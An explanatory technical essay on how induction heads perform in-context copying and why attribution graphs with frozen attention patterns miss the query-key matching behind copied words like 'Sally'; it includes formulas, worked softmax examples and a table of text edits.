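# Induction heads and in-context copying as a test of frozen-attention explanations

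## What frozen-attention explanations are, and why copying tests them

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a capable language model predicts "Sally" as the next word. In this kind of copying, which researchers call induction, a word appears for the second time and the model predicts whatever followed it the first time. An explanation of the example has to account for both the model's prediction of "Sally" and the reason for it, which is that "Aunt" came directly before "Sally" earlier in the text.

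Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. One of its main tools for explaining a single prediction is the attribution graph, a diagram of how parts of the model's internal representation affect one another and the output on one prompt. These graphs usually rely on a simplification called frozen attention, which takes where the model attends as given. When the model repeats the name "Sally" from earlier in a prompt, the graph can show that information came from the earlier mention, but not why the model attended to it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and presents this "Sally" prompt as a case where it falls short.

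### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector starts as a numerical encoding of the token, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A linear map then converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token that could come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and only carries the results of earlier layers to later ones.

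A transformer alternates between MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers and attention layers. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each adding its output to the residual stream.

A head does two separable jobs. It first computes an attention score for the current position $i$ and every position $j$ up to and including it:

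$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, x_j$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices that the model learned in training. The vector $W_Q x_i$ is the query and $W_K x_j$ the key, so the score is large when query and key point the same way. This part of the head is its QK circuit. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

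$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

These weights are the attention pattern. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the middle score rises to 2, the weight on the first position drops to 0.47, even though its score is still 2.

The head's other job is to carry content. Its OV circuit takes what stands at each position, transforms it with two more learned matrices, and writes the weighted sum at the current position:

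$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} \, W_O W_V \, x_j$$

In the Sally prompt, the current position is the second "Aunt". The QK circuit determines how much the head attends to "Sally", and the OV circuit determines what information the head moves from "Sally" to the current position.

### Features, transcoders and graphs

A single artificial neuron in an MLP layer often responds to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers try to describe the layer in terms of features instead. Features are directions in the space of activations that are active on few inputs and usually have a recognisable meaning, such as "the current token is Sally". Researchers find them with sparse dictionary learning, which trains a second network to rebuild the model's activations from a few of these directions at a time.

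A transcoder stands in for an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input and learns to reproduce the layer's output using sparse features. Ameisen and colleagues used a version whose features can also write to all later layers, and trained it on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a smaller, 18-layer model. When the largest transcoder replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts the model found very easy. When the researchers study a single prompt, they add back whatever the transcoder missed as an error term, so that the outputs match exactly.

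The attribution graph is built from this patched model. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the value $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over every linear route from source to target, through the OV circuits of attention heads or directly along the residual stream. The total input to a feature, before its activation function applies, is the sum of its incoming edges. Full graphs can have millions of edges, so a pruning step removes the weak ones. With the default settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

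One of their worked examples produces a good graph. The model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph shows three paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the correct position. "National" barely influences the output in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, where their method cannot detect its effect.

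A graph of this kind covers only one prompt. In an overview, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare such graphs to execution traces rather than general algorithms. For example, a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general.

### What freezing means

Freezing attention means running the model on a prompt, recording every head's attention pattern, and treating those weights as constants when tracing how one feature affects another. Researchers do this because the remaining interactions between features are then linear, so each feature's input is a sum of separate contributions.

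Freezing attention alone does not give linearity. The researchers also use transcoder features to bridge the nonlinear MLPs, and they hold fixed the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream. But attention is the part that matters for copying. In the OV formula above, the output is linear in the vectors $x_j$ when $A_{ij}$ is fixed. If $A_{ij}$ can vary, the output also depends on those vectors through the scores and the softmax, so it is no longer linear in them.

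Freezing attention patterns is an older idea than attribution graphs. Elhage and colleagues presented it as a thought experiment in which one runs a model twice, collecting the attention patterns on the first run and imposing them on the second. For a model made only of attention layers, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. They meant this to split the analysis into two parts, and went on to analyse the QK circuits separately. Ameisen and colleagues defend freezing on the same grounds, arguing that one can first understand what the model does given its attention patterns and then ask where the patterns came from. That order seems reasonable, but the graphs cover only the first step, and a reader can easily mistake it for a full explanation.

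Freezing attention is still common in 2026. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) freezes attention in its feature circuits and notes that the direct effects it computes are exact but leave out how features influence the attention patterns. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does the same for a model that handles images and text, and describes the result as locally linear around the given input. *DifFRACT* (2026), which studies a model that generates images, leaves explaining the attention patterns to future work as "a separate, harder problem".

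Leaving out how attention patterns are computed matters more for some behaviours than for others. Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on case studies in which attention was not central to the computation, and that they met many other cases in which the omission made their graphs "essentially useless". A fair test of the method therefore has to include some behaviour in which the output depends mainly on where the model attends.

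### Why copying is a good test

An explanation is hard to check when nobody knows the right answer, so one test is to apply the method to a mechanism that researchers have already worked out by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied language model, on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had earlier traced the behaviour to MLP neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's graph contained features that promote large numbers, which is roughly right, but some of them depended little on the starting year, and one would support 62 even when the starting year ended in 90.

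Goodfire picked that task partly because its circuit relies heavily on MLPs, the component that transcoders replace. Induction relies mainly on attention, and Elhage and colleagues first explained it in models with two attention layers and no MLPs. They traced the copying to two heads. The earlier head records at each position which token came before it, and the later one, the induction head, matches the current token against those records. Their analysis came years before transcoders and attribution graphs, so it did not depend on either. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) has since reported the same two steps in a model with only two heads, one per layer, trained on artificial sequences of items and labels. An attribution graph can therefore be checked against a known mechanism, which lies almost entirely in the part of the computation that freezing holds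 constant.

Copying is also a useful test because different mechanisms can produce the same copied word. In a model with a single attention layer, which cannot form induction heads, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of 12 heads still copied tokens to a significant degree. These heads attend to earlier tokens that are plausible next words according to the statistics of the training data, and raise the probability of those tokens. Such a head could attend from "Aunt" to "Sally" merely because names tend to follow "Aunt", regardless of which word came before "Sally". Once the patterns are frozen, this head and a true induction head can produce the same edge from "Sally" in the text to "Sally" in the output. An explanation that doesn't distinguish the two mechanisms is missing something important, even if its edges are accurate.

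To avoid this confusion, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads only by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Because no token is more likely than any other to follow a given token, only the earlier occurrence of the sequence can help predict the next one.

The Sally prompt is ordinary English and offers no such protection. The answer from small models also may not carry over in full to a large one. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning (the improvement of predictions as the text gets longer) as strong and causal for small models, but only medium for large ones. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) defines an induction head so that the repeated token only has to match loosely. If a method found something besides a literal match on "Aunt"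 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, that would not by itself count against the method, but it would clearly have failed if it found no match of any kind.

### Four questions about a copied word

A full explanation of the copying has to answer four questions.

1. Which token does the model copy? In the example it is "Sally", and the explanation should show the route by which its content reaches the output.
2. Why did the model attend to that position? "Because Sally was there" does not suffice, since "visiting" and "sad" were there too. For literal copying, Luger and colleagues describe the expected answer as a pairing of two features. The query carries one for the identity of the current token, here "Aunt", and the key carries one that marks a position as coming right after that same token.
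3. What would happen if the preceding token were different? Suppose the text began "I always loved visiting Cousin Sally" and still ended in "Aunt". If the model relies on a literal match, its support for "Sally" should fall. If it relies on a general preference for names, little should change.
4. Which earlier occurrence wins when several compete? A longer text might mention Aunt Sally, then Aunt Ruth, then Aunt Sally again, before it breaks off at "Aunt".

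The usual description of an induction head assumes a single earlier match, but a context can contain several. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a fairly small open model, a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times over and inspected induction heads in one of its layers. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third about evenly to all of them. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the word order of the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. These attention patterns come from a single model and do not establish how the heads tell a useful repetition from a useless one. But they do rule out any simple rule, such as always attending to the most recent match, as a description of all induction heads.

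Softmax makes this even harder, because the weight on one position depends on the scores of all the others. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended attribution graphs to cover attention scores. They point out that explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it did not attend elsewhere. They confirm that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt with "Sally", but leave open how it would choose among several names with titles.

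## The two-step circuit behind induction

The induction circuit connects three positions in the Sally prompt: the first "Aunt", the "Sally" right after it, and the second "Aunt". Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, divide the work of its two heads into five steps. In the Sally prompt they are:

1. A previous-token head in the earlier layer attends from "Sally" to the first "Aunt".
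2. The OV circuit of that head copies the identity of "Aunt" into the residual stream at "Sally". The vector there now encodes both that the token is "Sally" and that the token before it was "Aunt".
3. The induction head in the later layer takes its inputs from the right parts of the residual stream. Its query comes from the identity of the current token, its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, and the content it will copy from the identity of the token at each position.
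4. The query at the second "Aunt" matches the key at "Sally", since both encode "Aunt", so the attention score is high.
5. The OV circuit of the induction head carries "Sally" to the current position and raises its logit.

The previous-token head does the same thing at every position, so "visiting" also carries a record of "loved", and "Whenever" carries a record of the full stop before it. When the model reaches the second "Aunt", these records are already in place, and only the one at "Sally" matches.

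The word "Sally" has little to do with why the head attends there. Olsson and colleagues call information about the attended token "quite irrelevant" to an induction head's attention pattern, although the head copies that token. If the text had mentioned Aunt Ruth instead, the head would have attended to "Ruth" for the same reason. This is why the circuit can repeat sequences that never occurred in training. When the current token has not occurred earlier, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing.

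### Key composition

To see where the match comes from, we need to write out what $x_j$ contains when the induction head computes its score $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, x_j$.

Take a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, ignore normalisation, and let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$, the vector with which the residual stream starts. After the first layer, the vector at position $j$ is

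$$x_j = e_j + \sum_k A^{\text{prev}}_{jk} \, W^{\text{prev}}_{OV} \, e_k + \text{(other heads)}$$

where $A^{\text{prev}}$ is the attention pattern of the previous-token head and $W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}$ is the product of its two OV matrices. If the head puts all its weight on the previous position, the sum reduces to the single term $W^{\text{prev}}_{OV} \, e_{j-1}$. Leaving out the other heads, and using the plain embedding $e_i$ for the query, the score becomes

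$$s_{ij} \approx e_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, e_j \; + \; e_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K W^{\text{prev}}_{OV} \, e_{j-1}$$

When $i$ is at the second "Aunt" and $j$ is at "Sally", the first term compares "Aunt" with "Sally", and the second compares "Aunt" with "Aunt". The second term uses key composition, in which an earlier head's output forms part of a later head's keys. Induction requires the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}$ to give a large value when the tokens on its two sides are the same and a small one when they differ.

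The model also has to distinguish "this token is Aunt" from "the token before this one is Aunt". Otherwise the induction head would attend to the first "Aunt" as readily as to "Sally". In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how small models do this. The previous-token head copies the token's identity into a separate subspace of the residual stream, and the induction head's QK circuit translates it back into the usual encoding of tokens.

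Real queries also contain the output of first-layer heads, which adds further terms to the score. One such term can compare the token before the current one with the token two places before $j$, so that the head matches on two tokens. Elhage and colleagues found that some two-layer models develop a head that attends a little further back than the previous token, presumably because this allows longer matches. A longer match helps when a passage repeats word for word, but it would not help with the Sally prompt, where "visiting" comes before the first "Aunt" and a comma before the second.

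A small example shows how a match turns into a prediction. Suppose that the second "Aunt" can attend to ten positions, that the score is 6 at "Sally" and 0 at the other nine, and that the head would add 10 to the logit of "Sally" if it attended to nothing else. Call this last number the copy gain. Softmax gives "Sally" a weight of

$$A = \frac{e^6}{e^6 + 9} = \frac{403.4}{412.4} \approx 0.978$$

If the other positions add nothing to the logit of "Sally", the head contributes $0.978 \times 10 = 9.78$. If the text had read "Cousin Sally", all ten scores would be 0, the weight would be 0.1, and the contribution would be 1.

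Competing matches and long texts both reduce the weight on "Sally". If one of the nine other positions held the "Ruth" of an "Aunt Ruth", also with a score of 6, "Sally" and "Ruth" would each get a weight of about 0.495. With 1,000 positions and a single match, a score of 6 would give "Sally" a weight of only 0.288, and the score would have to rise to about 10.7 to bring the weight back to 0.978.

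### Why one attention layer is not enough

In a model with a single attention layer, no earlier head has written anything at "Sally". The key there depends only on the token and perhaps its position, so the score reduces to the first term of the formula and is the same whether the preceding word was "Aunt" or "Cousin".

A one-layer model can still learn what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which are associations between an earlier token, the current token and the next token that the two make more likely. But a head has to build each association from one function of the earlier and current tokens (its QK circuit) and another of the earlier and next tokens (its OV circuit). A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often observed such errors. Induction also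 needs a three-way relation, between the current token, the token to copy and the token before it, and a single layer cannot compute this efficiently.

In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024), Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky prove that a one-layer transformer needs to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do this task. Their proof uses communication complexity, the study of how much information two parties must exchange to solve a problem together.

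Suppose a text lists $n$ entries, each a title followed by a name. Every name is either Sally or Ruth, exactly one title is "Aunt", and the text ends with a second "Aunt". One person knows only the names and another only the titles, except that both know the last word. In a one-layer model, each head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so the first person can add up the names' part of that sum and pass on the totals, and the second can add the titles' part and work out the model's answer. But the first person does not know which name follows the first "Aunt", so the totals have to preserve all $n$ names, which takes about $n$ bits.

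The size of the totals depends on the number of heads $h$, the dimension $m$ of the vectors and the number of bits $p$ used for each number. The product of these three quantities must therefore grow at least in proportion to the text's length $n$, a bound that *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) gives as $hmp = \Omega(n)$. Two layers avoid this requirement because the first layer brings each title and name together at one position.

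The theorem rules out a one-layer model of fixed size that works at every length. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, notes the same limit before giving a multi-layer construction for induction. The theorem leaves open whether a large enough single layer could handle texts up to some fixed length.

Olsson and colleagues tested the same limitation by giving single layers the information they lack. They changed the architecture so that each key became a mixture of the key at its own position and the key at the position before:

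$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha) \, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha)) \, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns in training, and $\sigma$ maps it into the range from 0 to 1. With this change, the key at "Sally" can contain "Aunt" without help from another head. One-layer models then learned to improve markedly over the course of a text, which ordinary one-layer models do not, and two-layer models learned to do so earlier in training than usual. This is good evidence that ordinary one-layer models don't improve this way because their keys lack access to the preceding token. It is weaker evidence about large models, which could have other mechanisms as well.

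### Evidence from the weights of small models

Elhage and colleagues first checked the behaviour on random tokens repeated three times, using their two-layer models, which typically had 12 heads per layer. The candidate heads attended to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token, as the account predicts.

They then checked the weights. If the account is right, the OV circuit should raise the logit of each token it receives as input, and the key-composition matrix should match each token with itself. They tested for both by looking at the matrices' eigenvalues. An eigenvector is an input that a matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue of the OV circuit therefore means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, but all the induction heads had strongly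 positive eigenvalues in both matrices.

This could seem circular, since the researchers chose these heads for their strong key composition. They reply that strong composition does not imply positive composition, and that their selection did not favour positive eigenvalues in the OV circuits. This answers the objection fairly well. However, a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits, so the test shows copying on average, not for every token.

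A bug in the researchers' software had distorted their measurements of which heads feed into which, and the figures they later corrected showed more composition than they had first reported. The link to the previous-token head remained, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### How much the simple account explains

In a comment printed by Olsson and colleagues, Scherlis reports how well simple attention rules reproduce the two steps. Redwood's researchers took two-layer attention-only models and replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version. They compared the resulting increase in loss with the increase from removing the head altogether. Loss is higher the less probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference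 caused by removing the head. For the induction head, a rule that attends to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered about 65%. Letting the rule also match on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

So the previous-token head did almost exactly what its name suggests, while the induction head did something more complicated than the textbook rule.

Redwood's researchers also applied a stricter test, called causal scrubbing. To check a claim that some input to a component does not matter, they replace that input with one from an unrelated text and see whether the predictions get worse. Their model had two attention layers with eight heads each, and two of the heads were induction heads. After tokens for which induction tends to be useful, the loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when both induction heads received their inputs from another text. The benefit to be explained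 is therefore 0.053.

In the simple account, an induction head's query depends only on the current token's embedding, its keys depend only on what the previous-token head copied from one position back, and the content it copies depends only on the attended token's embedding. Testing these three claims one at a time recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the benefit. Testing them together recovered only 35%, because the errors add up and interact.

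The researchers then loosened the account step by step:

- They let the induction heads use the average effect of all the first-layer heads. Some of those heads attend largely to the current token and so change how the model represents it, which means that neither the query nor the copied content is a plain embedding. This raised the total to 62%.
- They let queries and keys depend on three tokens instead of one, which allows longer matches and raised the total to 76%.
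- Three first-layer heads attend to all earlier copies of the current token. The researchers treated these heads, when they feed the query, as if they attended to the current token alone. This has nearly the same effect, because every copy has the same embedding, and it raised the total to 86%.
- They allowed for exceptions in the previous-token head. In "I've", for example, the head attends from "ve" past the apostrophe to "I". With a simple rule for such cases, the total reached 89%.

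These percentages come from one small model and a selected set of tokens. They also depend on how strictly one reads the simple account, since if the query is supposed to be the bare embedding, even small changes to the representation of "Aunt" count against it. The revised accounts all still include a match between the current token and the token before the attended position, but that single comparison doesn't produce the whole attention score. If even a two-layer model combines several sources, a method that explains attention in a large model should find several contributions to the score at "Sally", with the match on "Aunt" among the largest.

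### Learning the match and the copy

Singh and colleagues studied the circuit by controlling parts of it during training. They trained two-layer attention-only models on short sequences that showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then repeated one of the characters. The model had to give the repeated character's label. The researchers reassigned the labels for each sequence, so the model could not memorise them and had to use the context. For a long stretch of training, it split its guesses between the two labels in the sequence and got half the answers right. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%.

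To find out what causes such a jump, the researchers used "clamping", which meant fixing some of the network's activations at their ideal values from the start of training so that the model only had to learn the rest. When they supplied only a perfect previous-token attention pattern, the jump barely changed. When they supplied everything the first layer does, it became much sharper, taking about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied the entire match, so that the model had to learn only the copying, the jump disappeared and the loss fell smoothly.

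From these and similar runs, Singh and colleagues conclude that the model learns three parts of the circuit together: copying the previous token in the first layer, matching queries to keys, and copying the label to the output. Each part is useful only when the others work, which would explain why training seems to make no progress for so long.

Adding more types of character slowed only the learning of the matching step, and adding more labels slowed only the learning of the copying step. This supports analysing the QK and OV circuits separately, at least on a small artificial task.

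The trained models had redundant heads. Removing any single second-layer head except the strongest made almost no difference. The strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, and so did all the other heads together. Three first-layer heads acted as previous-token heads, and each could support more than one induction head. A head can therefore perform induction even if removing it has no effect. For the same reason, a complete explanation of "Sally" may have to add up small contributions from many heads.

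### From small models to large ones

Tracing the circuit through the weights is much harder in larger models, which have many layers and MLPs. Olsson and colleagues therefore turn their behavioural definition of an induction head into two scores.

- For prefix matching, they repeat a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and average the attention that the head pays to the positions where induction would find the next token.
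- For copying, they check how much the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to, compared with the other tokens in the sample. The score runs from −1 to 1.

One head in their largest model, which has 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, scores 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. These scores agreed well with the weights in small attention-only models, where the researchers could compare the two. Besides copying literally, some heads that meet the definition also translate or match looser patterns.

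Their study followed 34 models throughout training. For each one, they measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had reached roughly 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of training. An advantage of 0.4 nats means giving the right token about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads appeared during the same period. Neither change occurred in one-layer models.

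Olsson and colleagues also compared the model's predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the jump. The model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction head should make this mistake, although a single paragraph is only an illustration.

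The timing alone does not prove that induction heads caused the improvement, since other mechanisms could have formed in the same window. Ablation, which means removing a component to see what changes, provides stronger evidence. When the researchers removed individual heads from small attention-only models, they found that almost all of the improvement over the course of a text depended on the induction heads.

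Olsson and colleagues set one head's output to zero while freezing every attention pattern at its values from a normal run. If they remove a previous-token head this way, the induction head still attends to "Sally", because its attention pattern comes from the normal run. The experiment can therefore show that an induction head's output is important, but not that the previous-token head helps direct its attention. They also ran ablations that let the patterns change, but their main results come from the frozen version.

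They ran no ablations on their full-scale models, citing the cost. For the stronger claim that induction heads produce most of the improvement over a text, not just some of it, they rate their evidence as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium but only correlational in large models. That seems fair. Large models clearly contain heads that copy repeated sequences, but it is less clear how much of the models' use of context these heads account for. The Sally prompt needs only the narrower claim that such heads exist.

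Others have independently observed this behaviour in public models. In another comment printed with the paper, Tom Lieberum reports that when a paragraph repeats, some heads in GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B attend from almost every token to the one that followed it the first time. The heads that Saanum and Schulz examined in a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, behave similarly. These observations show where the heads attend, but do not establish how they find the right position.

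An induction head can find "Sally" in more than one way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of heads that match through positional information. An earlier head copies the position of the first "Aunt" to the second "Aunt", and the induction head shifts that position forward by one to reach "Sally". This requires a model that adds positional information to the residual stream, which models with the popular rotary encoding don't do. Such a head would pass the same tests on random tokens as one that relies on key composition, but the explanation for its attention would be different, because the earlier head stores a position at the second "Aunt" instead of recording "Aunt" at "Sally".

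## What freezing the attention pattern removes

Freezing the attention pattern preserves an induction head's copying but removes its search for the token to copy. The formulas for a single head show what is lost, and the worked example of the two-step circuit shows how large the loss can be.

### Two ways to change a head's output

A head's output at position $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$. Suppose that something earlier in the model changes slightly, so that each vector $x_j$ changes by a small amount $\delta x_j$. By the product rule, the output then changes by

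$$\delta o_i = \underbrace{\sum_j A_{ij} \, W_O W_V \, \delta x_j}_{\text{new content, old pattern}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_j \delta A_{ij} \, W_O W_V \, x_j}_{\text{old content, new pattern}}$$

Call these the content term and the pattern term. The pattern term depends on how the attention scores change, and a score can change through the query or through the key:

$$\delta s_{ij} = \delta x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, x_j + x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, \delta x_j$$

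Softmax turns these changes into changes in the weights:

$$\delta A_{ij} = A_{ij} \Big( \delta s_{ij} - \sum_k A_{ik} \, \delta s_{ik} \Big)$$

The weight on a position therefore rises only if its score rises by more than the attention-weighted average. A change at one position can also reduce the weight on another whose score stayed the same.

Freezing attention means setting every $\delta A_{ij}$ to zero. The content term survives intact, and the pattern term disappears, together with everything that queries and keys do. (For larger changes there is also a product of the two changes, which freezing removes as well.)

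In the Sally prompt, replacing "Sally" with "Ruth" acts mainly through the content term, since the head attends to the same position but the name there is different. Replacing either "Aunt" acts through the pattern term. Replacing the first changes what the previous-token head writes at "Sally", which the induction head uses as a key, and replacing the second changes the query.

The pattern term matters most for a head that has to pick one position out of many with different contents, as an induction head does. If every position that a head attends to carried the same content, moving attention between them would change nothing.

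### What the edges of a graph contain

An edge in an attribution graph measures only the content term. Written out in full, the value that Ameisen and colleagues give to the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^\top \, J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t} \, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

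The source has activation $a_s$, sits at position $c_s$, and writes the vector $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ at layer $\ell$. The target sits at position $c_t$ and reads the residual stream at layer $\ell_t$ along the direction $W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$. The Jacobian $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is a matrix of derivatives that describes how a change in the residual stream at the source reaches the target. The triangle means that the researchers put stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, the normalisation denominators and the attention patterns, so the software treats these quantities as constants when it computes derivatives.

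Stopping the gradient at the attention patterns removes influence that no other edge captures. Stopping it at the MLP outputs loses little in principle, because influence that passes through an MLP reappears as edges into and out of the transcoder features. Fixing a normalisation denominator mainly distorts the size of an effect, because the denominator is a single number that divides a whole vector. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why perturbations in their patched model differ so much in size from those in the original.

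The Jacobian expands into a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either stays at its position through the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or moves from position $j$ to position $i$ through a head $h$, which multiplies the vector by $A^h_{ij} W^h_O W^h_V$. The attention weights in this sum are numbers recorded from one run, and the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ do not appear in it.

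For an input token, the embedding takes the place of the source feature's output, and for a candidate next word, the direction that reads off its logit takes the place of the target's encoder. So we can apply the formula to the earlier example, in which the second "Aunt" sees ten positions, the score is 6 at "Sally" and 0 elsewhere, and the copy gain is 10:

- The token "Sally" reaches the output in one step through the induction head. Its edge is the attention weight times the copy gain, $0.978 \times 10 = 9.78$.
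- The first "Aunt" has a path through both heads. The previous-token head carries it to "Sally", and the induction head carries it on as content. But the record "preceded by Aunt" is useful as a key, and there is no reason why copying it to the output should favour "Sally". Elhage and colleagues found that such paths through two OV circuits had little effect in their two-layer model. The edge is therefore close to zero.
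- The second "Aunt" keeps its direct path along the residual stream. In the analysis of Elhage and colleagues, this path mostly reflects which tokens tend to follow which in general, as "Obama" follows "Barack". It can show that "Sally" is a fairly common word after "Aunt", but it contains nothing about the query.

The two matching tokens therefore have almost no connection to the output through the match. In a full-sized model, there may also be features at "Sally" that respond to the preceding word. Such a feature would keep its incoming edge from the first "Aunt" but lose the path through which it increases attention to "Sally", so pruning may remove it.

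The finished graph doesn't show this loss, because its edges still add up to the full 9.78. Ameisen and colleagues score each graph for completeness, but the score falls only when important nodes receive input from error terms. Frozen attention weights are not error terms, so they don't lower it.

The formula also limits what we can learn from one graph about other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an edge has two parts. The part directly along the residual stream depends on a weight that is the same for every prompt, while the part through attention also depends on the current prompt's attention pattern. In the edge from "Sally", the copy gain of 10 would apply to any text in which this head attends to "Sally". The factor of 0.978 differs from text to text, and the graph does not explain it.

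### Replacing "Aunt" with "Cousin"

In the worked example, replacing the first "Aunt" with "Cousin" lowers the weight on "Sally" to 0.1 and the head's contribution to 1.0.

The frozen model keeps the attention weights from the original text when the same replacement is made. The previous-token head still writes "Cousin" at "Sally". The induction head still gives "Sally" a weight of 0.978, because that number is now a constant, and contributes 9.78. The frozen model therefore doesn't reproduce the drop of about 8.8 that occurs when the attention weights are recomputed.

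The table compares the two models under several edits. It assumes that the text also mentions a Cousin Ruth somewhere among the ten positions.

| Edit to the text | Real weight on the copied position | Real contribution to "Sally" | Frozen contribution to "Sally" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.978 | 9.78 | 9.78 |
| "Sally" becomes "Jane" | 0.978 | 0 | 0 |
| First "Aunt" becomes "Cousin" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.78 |
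| Last "Aunt" becomes "Uncle" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.78 |
| "Cousin Ruth" becomes "Aunt Ruth" | 0.495 | 4.95 | 9.78 |

The frozen model correctly predicts which name the head copies, but it is wrong about every edit that affects the match. In the last row, the words "Aunt Sally" are unchanged, but a second match elsewhere takes half of the attention. The frozen model's attention cannot change to reflect this.

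A researcher could build a new graph for the "Cousin" text, using the new weight of 0.1, and it would show an edge of 1.0. Comparing the two graphs would show that the edge from "Sally" had shrunk, but neither graph would contain a path from "Aunt" or "Cousin" to the change. The comparison works only because the researcher already suspected "Aunt" and replaced it.

The usual checks on attribution graphs also miss this error. Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by suppressing or boosting features in the original model while holding the attention patterns at their values from the undisturbed run. Suppressing the first "Aunt" this way would hardly reduce support for "Sally", so "Aunt" would seem not to matter. They acknowledge that, with the patterns frozen, such experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm the direct edges, and that the real test is whether longer chains of features behave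 as the graph predicts. In a broader comparison, they disturbed both the patched model and the original and found that the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect agreement). They froze the attention patterns in both models there too, so the figure is not evidence about attention.

### Why unfreezing the gradient is not enough

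Removing the stop-gradient restores the pattern term by letting derivatives flow through the softmax, but the term is far too small when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position.

If only the score at "Sally" varies and the other nine stay at 0, its weight is

$$A = \frac{e^s}{e^s + 9} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - \ln 9)}}$$

The weight $A$ is a sigmoid, or S-shaped, function of the score. It is 0.10 at a score of 0, 0.45 at 2, 0.86 at 4 and 0.98 at 6. The slope is $A(1 - A)$, which is only 0.021 at a weight of 0.978, where the curve has flattened out, or saturated.

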